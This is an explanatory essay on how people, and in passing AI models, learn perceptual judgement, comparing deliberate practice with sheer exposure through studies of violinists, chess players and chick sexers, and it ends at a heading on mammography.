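# Deliberate practice and volume of examples in learning perceptual judgement, by people and by AI models

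## Deliberate practice, exposure and feedback

Perceptual judgement is sorting or rating things by how they look, sound or read. It is usually fast, and people who do it well often cannot state the rule they follow. Poultry workers use it to tell male chicks from female ones, radiologists use it to read mammograms, and editors use it when they suspect that a machine wrote a text. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have studied how people develop such skills. They disagree about how much of the skill comes from deliberate practice, which is demanding training aimed at particular weaknesses, and how much comes from seeing many examples. The question now also applies to AI models, which learn to judge images and text from more examples than a person could see in a lifetime.

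Suppose two clerks at a mint check coins for counterfeits, and each has judged 100,000 of them. One now catches most of the fakes and rarely rejects a genuine coin, while the other has not improved since the first month. The number of judgements can't explain this difference, so it must come from something else about the judgements or from the clerks themselves.

Both clerks have had plenty of exposure, meaning they have encountered many examples, whether or not anyone told them what the examples were. A label is the recorded right answer for an example, such as a ledger entry showing that the mint's laboratory tested a coin and found it counterfeit. Feedback is information, given after a judgement, about whether it was right. A label in the ledger becomes feedback only if it reaches the clerk, preferably while the clerk still remembers the coin. Transfer means doing better on examples or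 tasks that were not in the training. A clerk who has memorised 500 training coins may be no better at judging new ones.

### Telling skill from eagerness

Measuring a clerk's improvement is harder than it looks. Suppose a test batch has 1,000 coins, 100 of them counterfeit. The true positive rate is the share of targets (here, the 100 counterfeits) that the judge flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets (the 900 genuine coins) that the judge flags. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 calls that are right.

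| The clerk's habit | Counterfeits flagged (of 100) | Genuine coins flagged (of 900) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every coin | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Flags a coin when fairly sure | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Flags a coin at the slightest doubt | 95 | 285 | 95% | 32% | 71% |

A clerk who never looks at a coin scores higher on accuracy than one who catches four fakes in five. The last two rows could describe the same person on different days. On the second day the clerk knows nothing new about coins but is more willing to call them counterfeit, which raises both rates.

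Psychologists who study such decisions use a measure called d′, which stays the same when only the readiness to flag coins changes. It is calculated as d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate), where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The cautious day gives 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the eager day gives 1.64 + 0.48 = 2.12. The formula assumes that the strength of the impression a coin makes follows one bell curve for genuine coins and another of equal width for false ones. A clerk who flags coins at random scores zero, however many they flag.

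Accuracy also depends on the proportion of fakes in the test. In a batch of 900 counterfeits and 100 genuine coins, the same shift towards flagging more coins would raise accuracy from 81% to 92%, and a supervisor could easily mistake that for learning. One-sided feedback can cause this shift, because a clerk who hears only about missed fakes has reason to flag more.

### What counts as deliberate practice

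The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson used a narrower definition of practice than the everyday one of doing something often. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) reviewed research on learning and listed the conditions under which practice works: the learner wants to improve and makes an effort, the task suits what the learner already knows, feedback is immediate and informative, and the learner repeats the same or similar tasks. They argued that even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback. They found these conditions in the solitary practice of violin students, whose teachers design exercises for the time between lessons.

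Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, later set out four criteria for deliberate practice in the strict sense. A well-qualified teacher trains the learner individually, conveys a goal that the learner can hold in mind while practising, and prescribes an activity that gives immediate feedback on each attempt. The learner makes repeated attempts, revising each time, and gradually gets closer to the goal. Ericsson and Harwell call a chess player's solitary study, without such a teacher, purposeful practice. They call merely doing one's job, or playing tennis with friends, naïve practice.

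Routine work teaches little partly because it contains few useful attempts. Ericsson and colleagues point out that in a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of them relevant to a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred attempts, all of which can go to that weakness. Mistakes at work are also expensive, so people stay with the methods they trust. The clerks get even fewer useful examples than the batter. If one coin in 10,000 is false, a clerk who has judged 100,000 coins has seen about ten counterfeits.

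The violin is an awkward model for perceptual judgement, though, because students can often hear their own wrong notes, their hearing being ahead of their playing. A clerk who accepts a counterfeit coin thought it looked genuine, so the correction has to come from outside, as a label. Much training in perceptual judgement also uses labelled images on a screen, with no personal teacher, and under the strict definition that is purposeful practice at best. Researchers disagree about how strictly to read the definition. Ericsson and Harwell wrote largely to contest a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) in which a much broader range of structured activities counted as deliberate practice.

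### Two accounts of how judges improve

In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (2006), Ericsson argues that people soon stop improving through routine experience. Beginners concentrate hard and make gross mistakes, but for most everyday skills they reach an acceptable standard quickly, often in under 50 hours. Their performance then becomes automatic, so they can no longer make specific adjustments to what they do, and they stop improving. Experts avoid this by seeking out tasks just beyond their reach and working on them with feedback.

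Ericsson has a good deal of evidence that years on the job are a poor guide to skill. Length of experience correlates only weakly with job performance after the first two years. Wine experts who cannot see the bottle describe and discriminate wines only slightly better than regular drinkers do. General physicians become less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they have been out of training. Some of that decline may have nothing to do with routine, since doctors who trained 30 years ago also learned different medicine. Experienced workers whose performance has levelled off can still improve. Ericsson and colleagues cite typesetters with around ten years' experience whose performance rose by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once a bonus rewarded it. The gains show that the typesetters had been working far below their capacity, but the bonus may simply have made them try harder.

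The rival account goes back to Eleanor Gibson, whose 1969 book started the modern study of perceptual learning, the lasting improvement that experience brings in picking out the features that matter. Adolph and Kretch, in *Gibson's Theory of Perceptual Learning*, explain that for Gibson the light and sound reaching the senses already contain the information a person needs, and learners get better at extracting it. Children learning to read, for example, learn to notice the features that distinguish letters, such as curves, straight lines and symmetry, and to ignore changes in size and slant.

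Kellman and Massey (2013), in *Perceptual Learning, Cognition, and Expertise*, divide the gains from perceptual learning into two kinds. In discovery effects, learners find out which features and relations matter for a classification. In fluency effects, they pick up those features and relations faster and with less mental effort. Kellman and Massey's standard example is a child who hears "dog" on seeing a white poodle, and again on seeing a black Labrador. After fairly few such encounters, the child can recognize a new kind of dog, though neither the child nor most adults could write down rules that separate dogs from cats and wolves. Training based on this account consists of many short trials with very little explanation. In each trial, the learner classifies a different example and usually gets feedback. The examples must vary, because if every counterfeit in the training set were scratched,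 learners couldn't tell whether the scratches mattered.

Kellman and a colleague tested perceptual training on aircraft instruments in the early 1990s. In short timed trials, trainees looked at arrays of flight displays and classified what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing or turning. After less than an hour, novices read the displays as accurately as civil pilots with an average of 1,000 hours of flying, and faster. Experienced pilots who took the same training cut their reading time by 60%. The test resembled the training, and reading a display on the ground is only a small part of flying, so the novices had not become better pilots than the experienced group. Still, the result fits both accounts fairly well. Ericsson could take it as evidence that 1,000 hours of routine flying can leave a weakness uncorrected, and Kellman could take it as evidence that well-chosen examples improve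 perception quickly without a coach.

Ericsson sees automatic performance as the point where learning stops, while Kellman and Massey think it prepares the learner for the next discovery. They interpret the same old study differently. In the 1890s William Bryan and Noble Harter followed telegraph operators learning to receive Morse code and found long plateaus, after which some operators improved again. Ericsson and colleagues conclude that mere repetition had often left the operators stuck, and that improving further took an effortful reorganisation of the skill. They add that a later researcher avoided the plateaus altogether with better training methods. Kellman and Massey conclude that continued practice on the plateau was making the operators' recognition of the code automatic, which freed attention for larger patterns.

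On Ericsson's account, the clerk who is stuck will improve very little from another 100,000 coins under the same conditions, and will start improving again by working hard on specific errors, ideally with a teacher who diagnoses them. Ericsson would also expect a clerk who does become expert to be able to say a fair amount about what to look for, since Ericsson and Harwell report that expert performers can voice their thoughts as they plan and evaluate. On Kellman and Massey's account, a few short sessions with varied, labelled coins should quickly improve the clerk's speed and accuracy. These gains should carry over to new coins, though the clerk may never be able to explain them. Neither account gives much weight to the number of coins alone, but laboratory researchers have recorded perceptual learning in people who got no feedback, so exposure alone can have some effect.

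### When experience can teach anything

All of this assumes that there is something to learn. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying fire commanders and others who judge well under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting it. First, the situation must contain cues that a person could in principle observe and that have a stable relationship to what is true or about to happen. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

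Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some of them could spot infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which were new to the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. The first condition is not met when someone tries to predict the price of a single share, because public information that could predict it would already have moved the price. A counterfeit that looked identical to a genuine coin would fool both clerks, whether they had seen 100,000 coins or ten million.

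Cues can also be real but weak. Kahneman and Klein accept that statistical formulas tend to outperform people in such cases, because people have trouble detecting faint regularities and apply them inconsistently. Their rule is therefore about human learners, and a machine may be able to use a cue that a person would not find.

The second condition can fail while the learner seems to be succeeding. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting. A mint could mislead its clerks in a similar way. If it melts every coin a clerk flags and records it as counterfeit, every flag will count as correct, even if the coin was genuine.

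People can be confident in their judgements without being accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. Skill at one task also may not carry over to a related one. An auditor may be good with accounts receivable and poor at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a supervisor can infer little about how well a clerk judges new silver coins from how well the clerk judges old ones.

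If the coins do contain usable cues, four differences could lie behind the clerks' equal totals. In most trades these differences occur together, because senior people have usually seen more cases, heard about more outcomes, handled harder material and had more teaching. A correlation between years of experience and skill therefore cannot separate their effects. An experimenter can hold three fixed and vary the fourth, and can assign learners at random so that talent, which Kahneman and Klein say "surely matters", evens out between the groups.

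One difference is the number of examples, and the number that matters may be the ten counterfeits rather than the 100,000 coins. A second is labels, meaning whether anyone established what each coin was and whether the clerk found out. A third is the choice of examples, which includes how many fakes the clerk saw, how varied they were, and whether they included the kind that this clerk kept missing. The last is instruction, which means telling the learner where to look and why. The neonatal researchers used the nurses' cues to write a course that taught new nurses the early signs of infection.

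## Violinists and chess players

The case for deliberate practice rests largely on violinists. For the 1993 study, Ericsson and colleagues asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to name students who might become international soloists. Ten of these students took part as the "best violinists". The researchers added ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained future teachers. The three groups matched in age and sex. All thirty students had played for at least ten years, and most had started at around eight.

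Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, and kept a diary for a week in 15-minute blocks. The researchers focused on practice alone because students control how much of it they do, and because 27 of the 30 gave it the highest rating for improving their playing. They added up the yearly estimates to age 18, so that the academy's own training would not affect the totals. By then the best violinists had practised alone for 7,410 hours on average, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by age 18, close to the best students' total. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in the level people finally reach.

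The diaries gave a partial check on the students' memories. Students overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week, apparently because they reported what they aimed to do. But the three groups overestimated by similar amounts, and the estimates had a correlation of .74 with the diaries, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A week's diary can't show whether a 23-year-old accurately remembers practising at eleven, however. The best and the good groups both practised roughly 24 hours in the diary week, so the reported difference in practice between them came entirely from their recollections of earlier years.

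By age 20 the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice, a number the journalist Malcolm Gladwell made famous as the "10,000-hour rule" in his 2008 book *Outliers*. Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule, saying the research never showed that a set number of hours makes someone an expert. Ericsson's estimate for winners of international piano competitions was nearer 25,000 hours.

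### A second group of violinists

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study in Cleveland, Ohio, with 13 students in each group. Recruiting them took four years. In Berlin, the interviewers had told students the purpose of the study, and nothing indicates that the interviewers didn't know which group each student was in. Either could have influenced the estimates. In Cleveland, the interviewers did not know the students' groups, and the students did not know that there were groups.

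| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In both cities the least accomplished group had practised far less than the other two. In Cleveland, though, most of the best violinists had practised less than the average good one. The difference between those two groups was small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that practising less helps, but it does undermine the claim that hours of practice separate the best from the good. The gap between the best and the good in Berlin may also have been partly chance, since a few students with unusual histories can shift the average of a group of ten a lot. The results may also differ because the Cleveland students were more advanced. They had successfully entered an average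 of 8.4 competitions, against 1.2 in Berlin, and practice may distinguish people less well at higher levels.

Under the strict definition of deliberate practice, a teacher designs the activities, but the 1993 Berlin study had counted all solitary practice. Macnamara and Maitra therefore also asked the Cleveland students to estimate separately how much time they had spent on activities designed by a teacher. These hours predicted skill no better than total hours of solitary practice, and the students rated teacher-designed practice slightly less useful.

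### What "variance explained" means

Macnamara and Maitra report that practice explained 48% of the variance in performance in Berlin and 26% in Cleveland. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because the Berlin figure is based on combining the best and good violinists into one group, while the Cleveland figure is based on three separate groups.

To see what such a percentage means, suppose someone has to guess how well each violinist in a group plays, on a numerical scale, knowing only the group's average. The most sensible guess for everyone is the average, and the variance is the average of the squared errors in these guesses. Now suppose the guesser learns how many hours each violinist has practised and adjusts the guesses. If the average squared error falls by 26%, practice explains 26% of the variance. The typical error, before squaring, falls by only about 14%, because the square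 root of 0.74 is 0.86. When the adjusted guesses plotted against hours of practice form a straight line, the share of variance explained equals the correlation squared, so a correlation of .5 corresponds to 25%.

The percentage describes differences among the people in a sample, not how much of anyone's skill came from practice. If all 100 violinists had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the variance, even though none of them could play without it. Hambrick and Macnamara (2019), in *More confusion about deliberate practice*, accept that practice improves a person's performance, but conclude that people who do similar amounts of it apparently should not expect to reach similar levels. A slow learner may need 12,000 hours to reach a level that a quick one reaches in 6,000. For the coin clerk who has stopped improving, it is more useful to know how practice changes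 one person's performance, which these percentages do not measure.

### Eighty-eight studies

Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, looked for the same relationship across many fields. They screened 9,331 articles and kept 88 studies that compared people's accumulated practice with their performance. They defined deliberate practice as any structured activity created to improve performance in a field. Their 2018 correction changed the percentages slightly.

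| Field | Correlations in the pool | People | Variance explained, 2014 | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The education studies mostly compared university students' study hours with their grades. The studies of professions covered computer programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and insurance sales, and contributed only seven correlations, which is weak evidence that practice hardly matters at work. Macnamara et al. suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in education and the professions, and that people may have started with different amounts of knowledge.

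Practice explained 20% of the variance in performance in studies that interviewed people about their past practice, as the Berlin study had, but only 5% in studies that logged practice as it happened. Logs should be more accurate, so the true relationship may be weaker than the overall figure suggests. Practice also explained more in predictable activities, such as running (24%), than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%). This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that a situation must have stable regularities before people can learn much from experience.

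### Which studies measured deliberate practice?

Ericsson and Harwell reply that very few of the 88 studies measured deliberate practice. One study of nursing students counted hours at lectures and seminars. For a study of athletes, the pooled figure included hours spent watching the sport on television. State-level athletes had watched nearly twice as much as international athletes, but the international athletes had received eight times as many hours of individual coaching. Adding these hours together hides the differences that the theory predicts.

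Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that measured deliberate practice or purposeful practice, the kind without a teacher. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance. They then adjusted for errors of measurement. A measure's reliability is how closely it agrees with itself when repeated, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The standard correction divides the variance explained by the reliability of both measures. Ericsson and Harwell took 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

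0.54² ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.61

On that calculation, practice explains 61% of the variance, which would justify the word "largely" in the original claim. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the same correlation of .54 gives 46%, which is too low to justify it. Ericsson and Harwell defend a lower reliability for the practice estimates because people estimate practice from long ago less consistently than practice from recent years. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability between 0.7 and 0.8, and that a paper he co-wrote had put it at 0.8 or more. The correction also assumes that memory errors are random. If successful players tend to remember more practice than they did, the relationship will look stronger than it was.

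Hambrick and colleagues make a more serious complaint, that the definition of deliberate practice has kept changing. In 1993 Ericsson and colleagues wrote that a teacher designs deliberate practice. In 1998 Ericsson wrote that performers could design it, and later papers went back and forth. Macnamara and Maitra give the example of a study of expert Scrabble players. Ericsson and co-authors wrote that the players' activities met the criteria for deliberate practice, but when the study appeared in the meta-analysis, Ericsson rejected it for violating the definition. Critics can't test the theory if they can't tell in advance which studies count.

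Ericsson and Harwell are right that hours of watching television should not be included in the analysis, but their narrower selection of studies does not show that having a teacher matters. In the studies they kept, the correlation between practice and performance was .56 where practice included individual teaching and .51 where it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Hambrick and Macnamara discuss another reanalysis, in which Miller and colleagues found a correlation of .40 for the studies they classified as deliberate practice and .21 for the rest. Hambrick and Macnamara could not work out what criteria Miller's team had used, and note that a correlation of .40 still leaves 84% of the variance unexplained.

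Ericsson and Harwell's strongest objection is to counting hours at all. In a follow-up study, older professional pianists had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, and young experts for 17,927. The older pianists played no better, because most of their later practice had only maintained what they could already do. Researchers also filmed children aged seven to nine practising alone. Like the clerks, the children repeated a task without finding out what they were getting wrong, and they played the piece through a few times with almost no improvement.

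### Patterns on a chessboard

Chess is closer to perceptual judgement than the violin is, because strong players see things in a position that weaker players miss. Hambrick, Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Born versus Made*, trace this idea to the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot, who in the 1940s asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. A grandmaster saw the core of the problem at once, while a weaker player found it with difficulty or missed it. Better players did not look further ahead than weaker ones.

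In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested how well a master, an intermediate player and a beginner remembered chess positions. Better players remembered more when the positions could have come from a real game, but the master's advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The study had only three players, but Ericsson and colleagues report the same pattern among experts in other fields. The master had become good at recognising arrangements that occur in chess, and Simon and Chase estimated that masters know about as many of these arrangements as an adult knows words.

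Players could learn these patterns in tournaments or by studying alone with books and records of games. In research published in 1996 and 2005, Neil Charness and colleagues asked tournament players how much time they had spent on various chess activities. Ericsson reports that solitary study was the best predictor of a player's rating, and that playing games brought no reliable benefit after the researchers accounted for solitary study. Ericsson and Harwell add that coached players had higher ratings but also studied more alone, so the researchers could not detect a separate effect of coaching.

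These results don't establish that practice works better than exposure, because solitary study differs from tournament play in several ways. In the time one tournament game takes, a player with a book can examine dozens of positions, choose the kinds that cause trouble, and compare each judgement with a master's analysis. Any of these differences could explain the benefit, and a survey of hours can't separate their effects.

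Chess players also differ in how much practice they need. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Hambrick and colleagues report in the 2020 review that the players' practice, alone and in groups, correlated with their ratings at .42, which explains 18% of the variance. Those who became masters had needed from 3,016 to 23,608 hours, or from 1,612 to 14,196 counting only solitary study. Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of the slower players had spent years playing socially and studying little, which would inflate their totals. That could account for part of the eightfold difference, but Macnamara et al. also note that players who started younger had higher ratings even after allowing for practice. Starting age, or something associated with it, seems to matter too.

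All of this evidence is correlational. No researcher assigned children at random to 3,000 or 10,000 hours of practice, and people who are good at something may practise more because they are good at it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg made this objection in 1996, arguing that people tend to give up what they do badly. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that their studies could not test whether the most talented people practise most. Macnamara et al. left out experiments that compared trained and untrained people, so their percentages don't show whether practice caused the differences in skill.

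Most of the studies also measure how well people perform, and a violinist needs trained hands as well as a trained ear. The 1993 paper mentions two occupations that depend on judgement, evaluating livestock and diagnosing from X-rays, where the best people have more than ten years of experience. But we can't tell from years in a job which part of the experience produced the skill. Among the professions in the 2014 meta-analysis, only soccer refereeing consists largely of judging what one has just seen.

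## Chick sexers

Chick sexers each make about a million perceptual judgements a year, deciding whether day-old chicks are male or female. Egg producers pay for this because male chicks eat feed but never lay, and the visible signs of sex, such as a cockerel's comb, take about a month to appear. Popular writers often use the job as the standard example of a skill that comes from sheer volume. Commoncog's *Chicken Sexing and Perceptual Learning as a Path to Expertise*, an essay on a website about business skills, describes a trainee who guesses while an expert answers yes or no, and who after two years is right 98% of the time but still doesn't know why.

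The method began with a rule that is easy to state. Nishio (2019), a Japanese farming researcher, writes that three scientists at an experiment station in Chiba found in 1924 that male chicks have a slight bump at the vent, the opening below the tail, and that females do not. The poultry farmer Manabu Kojima took their training, but when he tried the method at home, he found questionable bumps on many females. After examining 20,000 chicks, he wrote a guide to the different forms, which led to a standard that made sexing more accurate.

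A beginner can get only so far by calling every chick with a bump male, because some females have bumps too. In *Chick Sexing*, an article for Canadian poultry farmers, Beeson (1934) estimated that about 40% of females still have a perceptible bump at hatching. The rule would then be right for all the males and 60% of the females, or 80% overall. Beeson reached about 80% after two weeks of occasional practice. The same year, three students finished a two-week course with averages of 80%, 81% and 83% on live chicks, according to Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934), though each student's test covered only 75 birds. Commercial hatcheries want 98% or 99%, so most of a sexer's training goes into improving from about 80% to that level.

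### What the job involves

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional sexers who had worked full time for 24 years on average. They also watched a sixth, Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and uses both thumbs and a forefinger to turn the vent inside out, exposing a bump about the size of a pinhead. Carlson looked at each bump for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb.

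The five sexers had trained on live birds, which experts then checked. They recalled taking 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their peak. At their best they averaged 99.4% correct at 960 birds an hour. Such memories are not very reliable, but these sexers had reason to know their accuracy, because hatcheries kept careful records and paid by the number of birds correctly sexed. The UK government's *Chick Sexer* (2005), a guide for work permit officials, has similar figures: two to six months of initial training, and three years in all to sex at least 700 chicks an hour with at least 98% accuracy. Some people learn faster. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lucrative Art of Chicken Sexing* (2017), the star American sexer Ruby Sebree was sorting 1,100 birds an hour with 95% accuracy after only weeks of training.

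In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. A sexer who was right 95% of the time would have earned 95 cents on 100 chicks and owed $1.75 in penalties. The break-even point was just over 97%. A sexer would have made 28 cents per 100 chicks at 98% and about 78 cents at 99.4%, so an extra 1.4 points of accuracy nearly tripled the pay.

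Sexers also passed ambiguous chicks to colleagues, and if the colleagues disagreed, someone cut the bird open and looked at its sex organs. That gave the sexers the rapid and unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. At other times, sexers dealt with doubt by calling the chick male. Biederman and Shiffrar describe this as burying possible mistakes, presumably because a buyer of females will notice a cockerel among them, while nobody follows up a discarded male. A sexer who did this often would get one-sided feedback, like the mint clerk who hears only about missed fakes. None of the five sexers tried to even out a tray by calling doubtful chicks female when they had found far more males. If they distrusted their calls, they sorted the whole tray again, and they almost never changed a decision.

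Sexers who handled a million chicks a year therefore also had expert checks, frequent feedback on the chicks' sex, helpful colleagues and a strong financial motive. Their early training came close to deliberate practice in Ericsson's sense, except that nobody chose the chicks to suit a trainee's weaknesses. No hatchery would employ sexers who had handled a million chicks without ever learning the sex of any, so researchers lack the comparison they would need to measure the effect of volume alone.

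### One minute of instruction

Biederman first came across the problem in Eleanor Gibson's 1969 book on perceptual learning, which reproduced photographs of male and female vents. Biederman studied the pictures from time to time over almost two decades but could not work out how the sexes differed. Most of the other psychologists Biederman asked had failed too. They had labelled examples but did not know where in the pictures to look.

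Carlson solved this by circling the important spot on each photograph. Biederman and Shiffrar then saw that the male bump has a convex outline, while the female one is flat or concave. They put this on a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. Readers were told to find two large lobes near the bottom of each picture, then look at the bump between or just above the ends of the lobes. A male bump looks round and full, like a ball, while a female one looks flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree.

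The researchers tested the sheet on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted 18 photographs, half of them of male chicks, and got no feedback. The participants at one university then read the sheet and sorted the same pictures again in a different order. Those at another university sorted them again without reading anything.

| Group | First test | Second test |
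|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | not tested again |

After reading the instructions, the novices also got much the same pictures wrong as the professionals, who had decades of experience. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from .21 to .82, which suggests that the professionals were relying on much the same outline. Novices who had no instructions did not improve on a second look at the pictures, because they had neither labels nor guidance to show them what to change.

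The experiment does not show that a minute of reading can replace years of work. The photographs came from a 1941 article by T. H. Canfield, who chose them to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals did far worse on them than at work. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. The researchers suspect that the professionals still fell short of their usual 99% because a sexer holding a live chick can vary the pressure and watch the bump change shape, which a photograph doesn't allow. Some of the photographs were also misleading. All five professionals judged one female to be male because the camera angle made a concave bump look convex.

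The test also favoured the instructed novices. Biederman and Shiffrar had worked out the rule partly from the same 18 photographs, and the novices never had to apply it to a new chick, so the study did not measure transfer. The novices could take their time, while a professional has half a second. The two groups of novices came from different universities and were not randomly assigned, so something other than the instruction sheet could in principle explain the difference between them, although they started at the same level and the gain was large. Even if the novices had done as well in a hatchery, an accuracy of 84% would have cost them $4.76 per 100 chicks under the 1960s pay scheme.

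They would also have had to open the chicks' vents. Forsyth (1934), in *Learning to Sex Chicks*, says that beginners cannot practise this too much. If the sexer turns the vent out too little, the bump stays hidden, and if too far, the intestine slides out and covers it. Beeson quotes a Japanese saying, "learn to see with your fingers". Forsyth taught 15 hatcherymen for four days, after which six were 90% to 95% accurate and the others at least 80%. Those are impressive results for live birds, but Forsyth was reporting on his own pupils and did not describe the test. The Poultry Site's *Sexing Chicks in the Backyard Flock* estimates, without giving data, that most people who learn the basics from an amateur reach 60% to 70% at best. With one commercial machine, the operator only has to turn the chick's vent towards a camera, and software that draws on millions of pictures determines the sex,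 according to WATTAgNet's *Chick vent sexing machine uses AI to reduce labor*.

Psychologists still rely on the 1987 result. Barnes, Blair and colleagues (2022), in their paper on LAG-1, a computer model of learning and attention, cite it as a classic demonstration that novices improve quickly once someone tells them what to attend to. But no one appears to have published a replication with new photographs, live chicks or random assignment, so the finding rests on a single experiment with 36 novices.

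### The rare types

A minute of instruction conveys a lot, but sexers still need years to learn the job. The five professionals said that the later learning is mostly of the "types", the many forms that the bump and the folds around it can take. One had heard of 45 types for each sex, and another of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need to know the types because the simple outline is hard to see on unusual chicks.

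Canfield counted the types among 10,000 chicks from commercial flocks. Two closely related male types together made up 0.58% of the males. On average, a trainee has to look at about 3,400 chicks, half of them male, to see ten of these, which takes more than four working days at 100 chicks an hour. The ten chicks turn up hundreds of birds apart, and each one teaches the trainee little unless an expert checks it. Ten photographs of these types, next to photographs of the females they resemble, would take a few minutes to study.

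Biederman and Shiffrar suggest an album of this kind, which saves time in proportion to how rare the type is. They believed that Canfield's pictures were the only ones of their kind, and none of their sexers had ever seen such pictures or recalled simple diagrams from their training. But in 1934 Beeson had recommended a textbook with photographs of the types, and two young Canadians who learned from it wrote that constantly referring to it greatly sped up their progress. Beeson also insisted that nobody could learn from the book without live chicks.

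A type that makes up 0.58% of males can't explain why learning takes years, though, because a professional who handles a million chicks a year sees about 2,900 of them. Much rarer types could explain it. If a type made up only one male in 100,000, seeing ten examples would take two million chicks, or two years' work. Such types would hardly affect accuracy, since a sexer who misjudged every chick of 100 such types would be wrong about only one male in 1,000. This fits the sexers' reports that they generally reached their top accuracy in less than a year and spent the following years learning rare types.

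### Attention and intuition

In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) asks why people learn to recognise dogs and chairs without trying, yet need training to sex a chick. Experts in both tasks are fast and accurate and can't observe how they do it. Horsey thinks they rely on separate cues, even if they seem to take in the whole at once. Similarly, skilled readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower and then showed "rows", readers often said yes, because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing.

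In Horsey's account, people learn cues unconsciously if they see them many times while paying attention to them. People have evolved to pay this attention to faces and animals. With birds or tanks, they naturally notice some useful cues but miss others. With chicks they notice almost none, so someone has to point out the relevant features before repetition can have an effect. Horsey therefore sees instruction as directing attention and repeated exposure as making recognition fast and automatic.

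Part of Horsey's evidence is that people farmed poultry for millennia before anyone found the difference between male and female chicks, in the 1920s. But the bump is inside the vent, so farmers who never opened a vent never saw it. Biederman's two decades with the photographs support Horsey better, because the photographs showed the cue. Still, there were only 18 pictures, all difficult, and hundreds of clear ones might have revealed the difference without Carlson's help.

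Horsey also accepts that sexers often have no idea how they decide, and quotes the sexer R. D. Martin, whose colleague said: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Martin nonetheless wrote a book that explains the method. According to Burke's Backyard, an Australian television programme, the book tells sexers to look for a rudimentary organ that all males and 15% of females have, and the skill lies in telling those females from males. Other sexers can also describe what they look for. Some whom Biederman and Shiffrar met called males "round" and females "pointy". In *British chicken sexing in crisis*, Quine interviews Youngsim Jung Dixon, who sorts 1,200 chicks an hour and says that males look three-dimensional and females flat, except in about 10% of chicks, where the two look very similar.

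Sexers can explain how they judge most chicks, as Ericsson would expect of experts. They have more trouble explaining the remaining 10% or 15%, which better fit Kellman and Massey's account of skill without a rule the expert can state. Biederman and Shiffrar conjecture that experienced sexers recognise particular types among these chicks, using details that matter only for that type. Martin's colleague may have recognised a cockerel this way, from something other than the bump.

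## Radiologists who read mammograms

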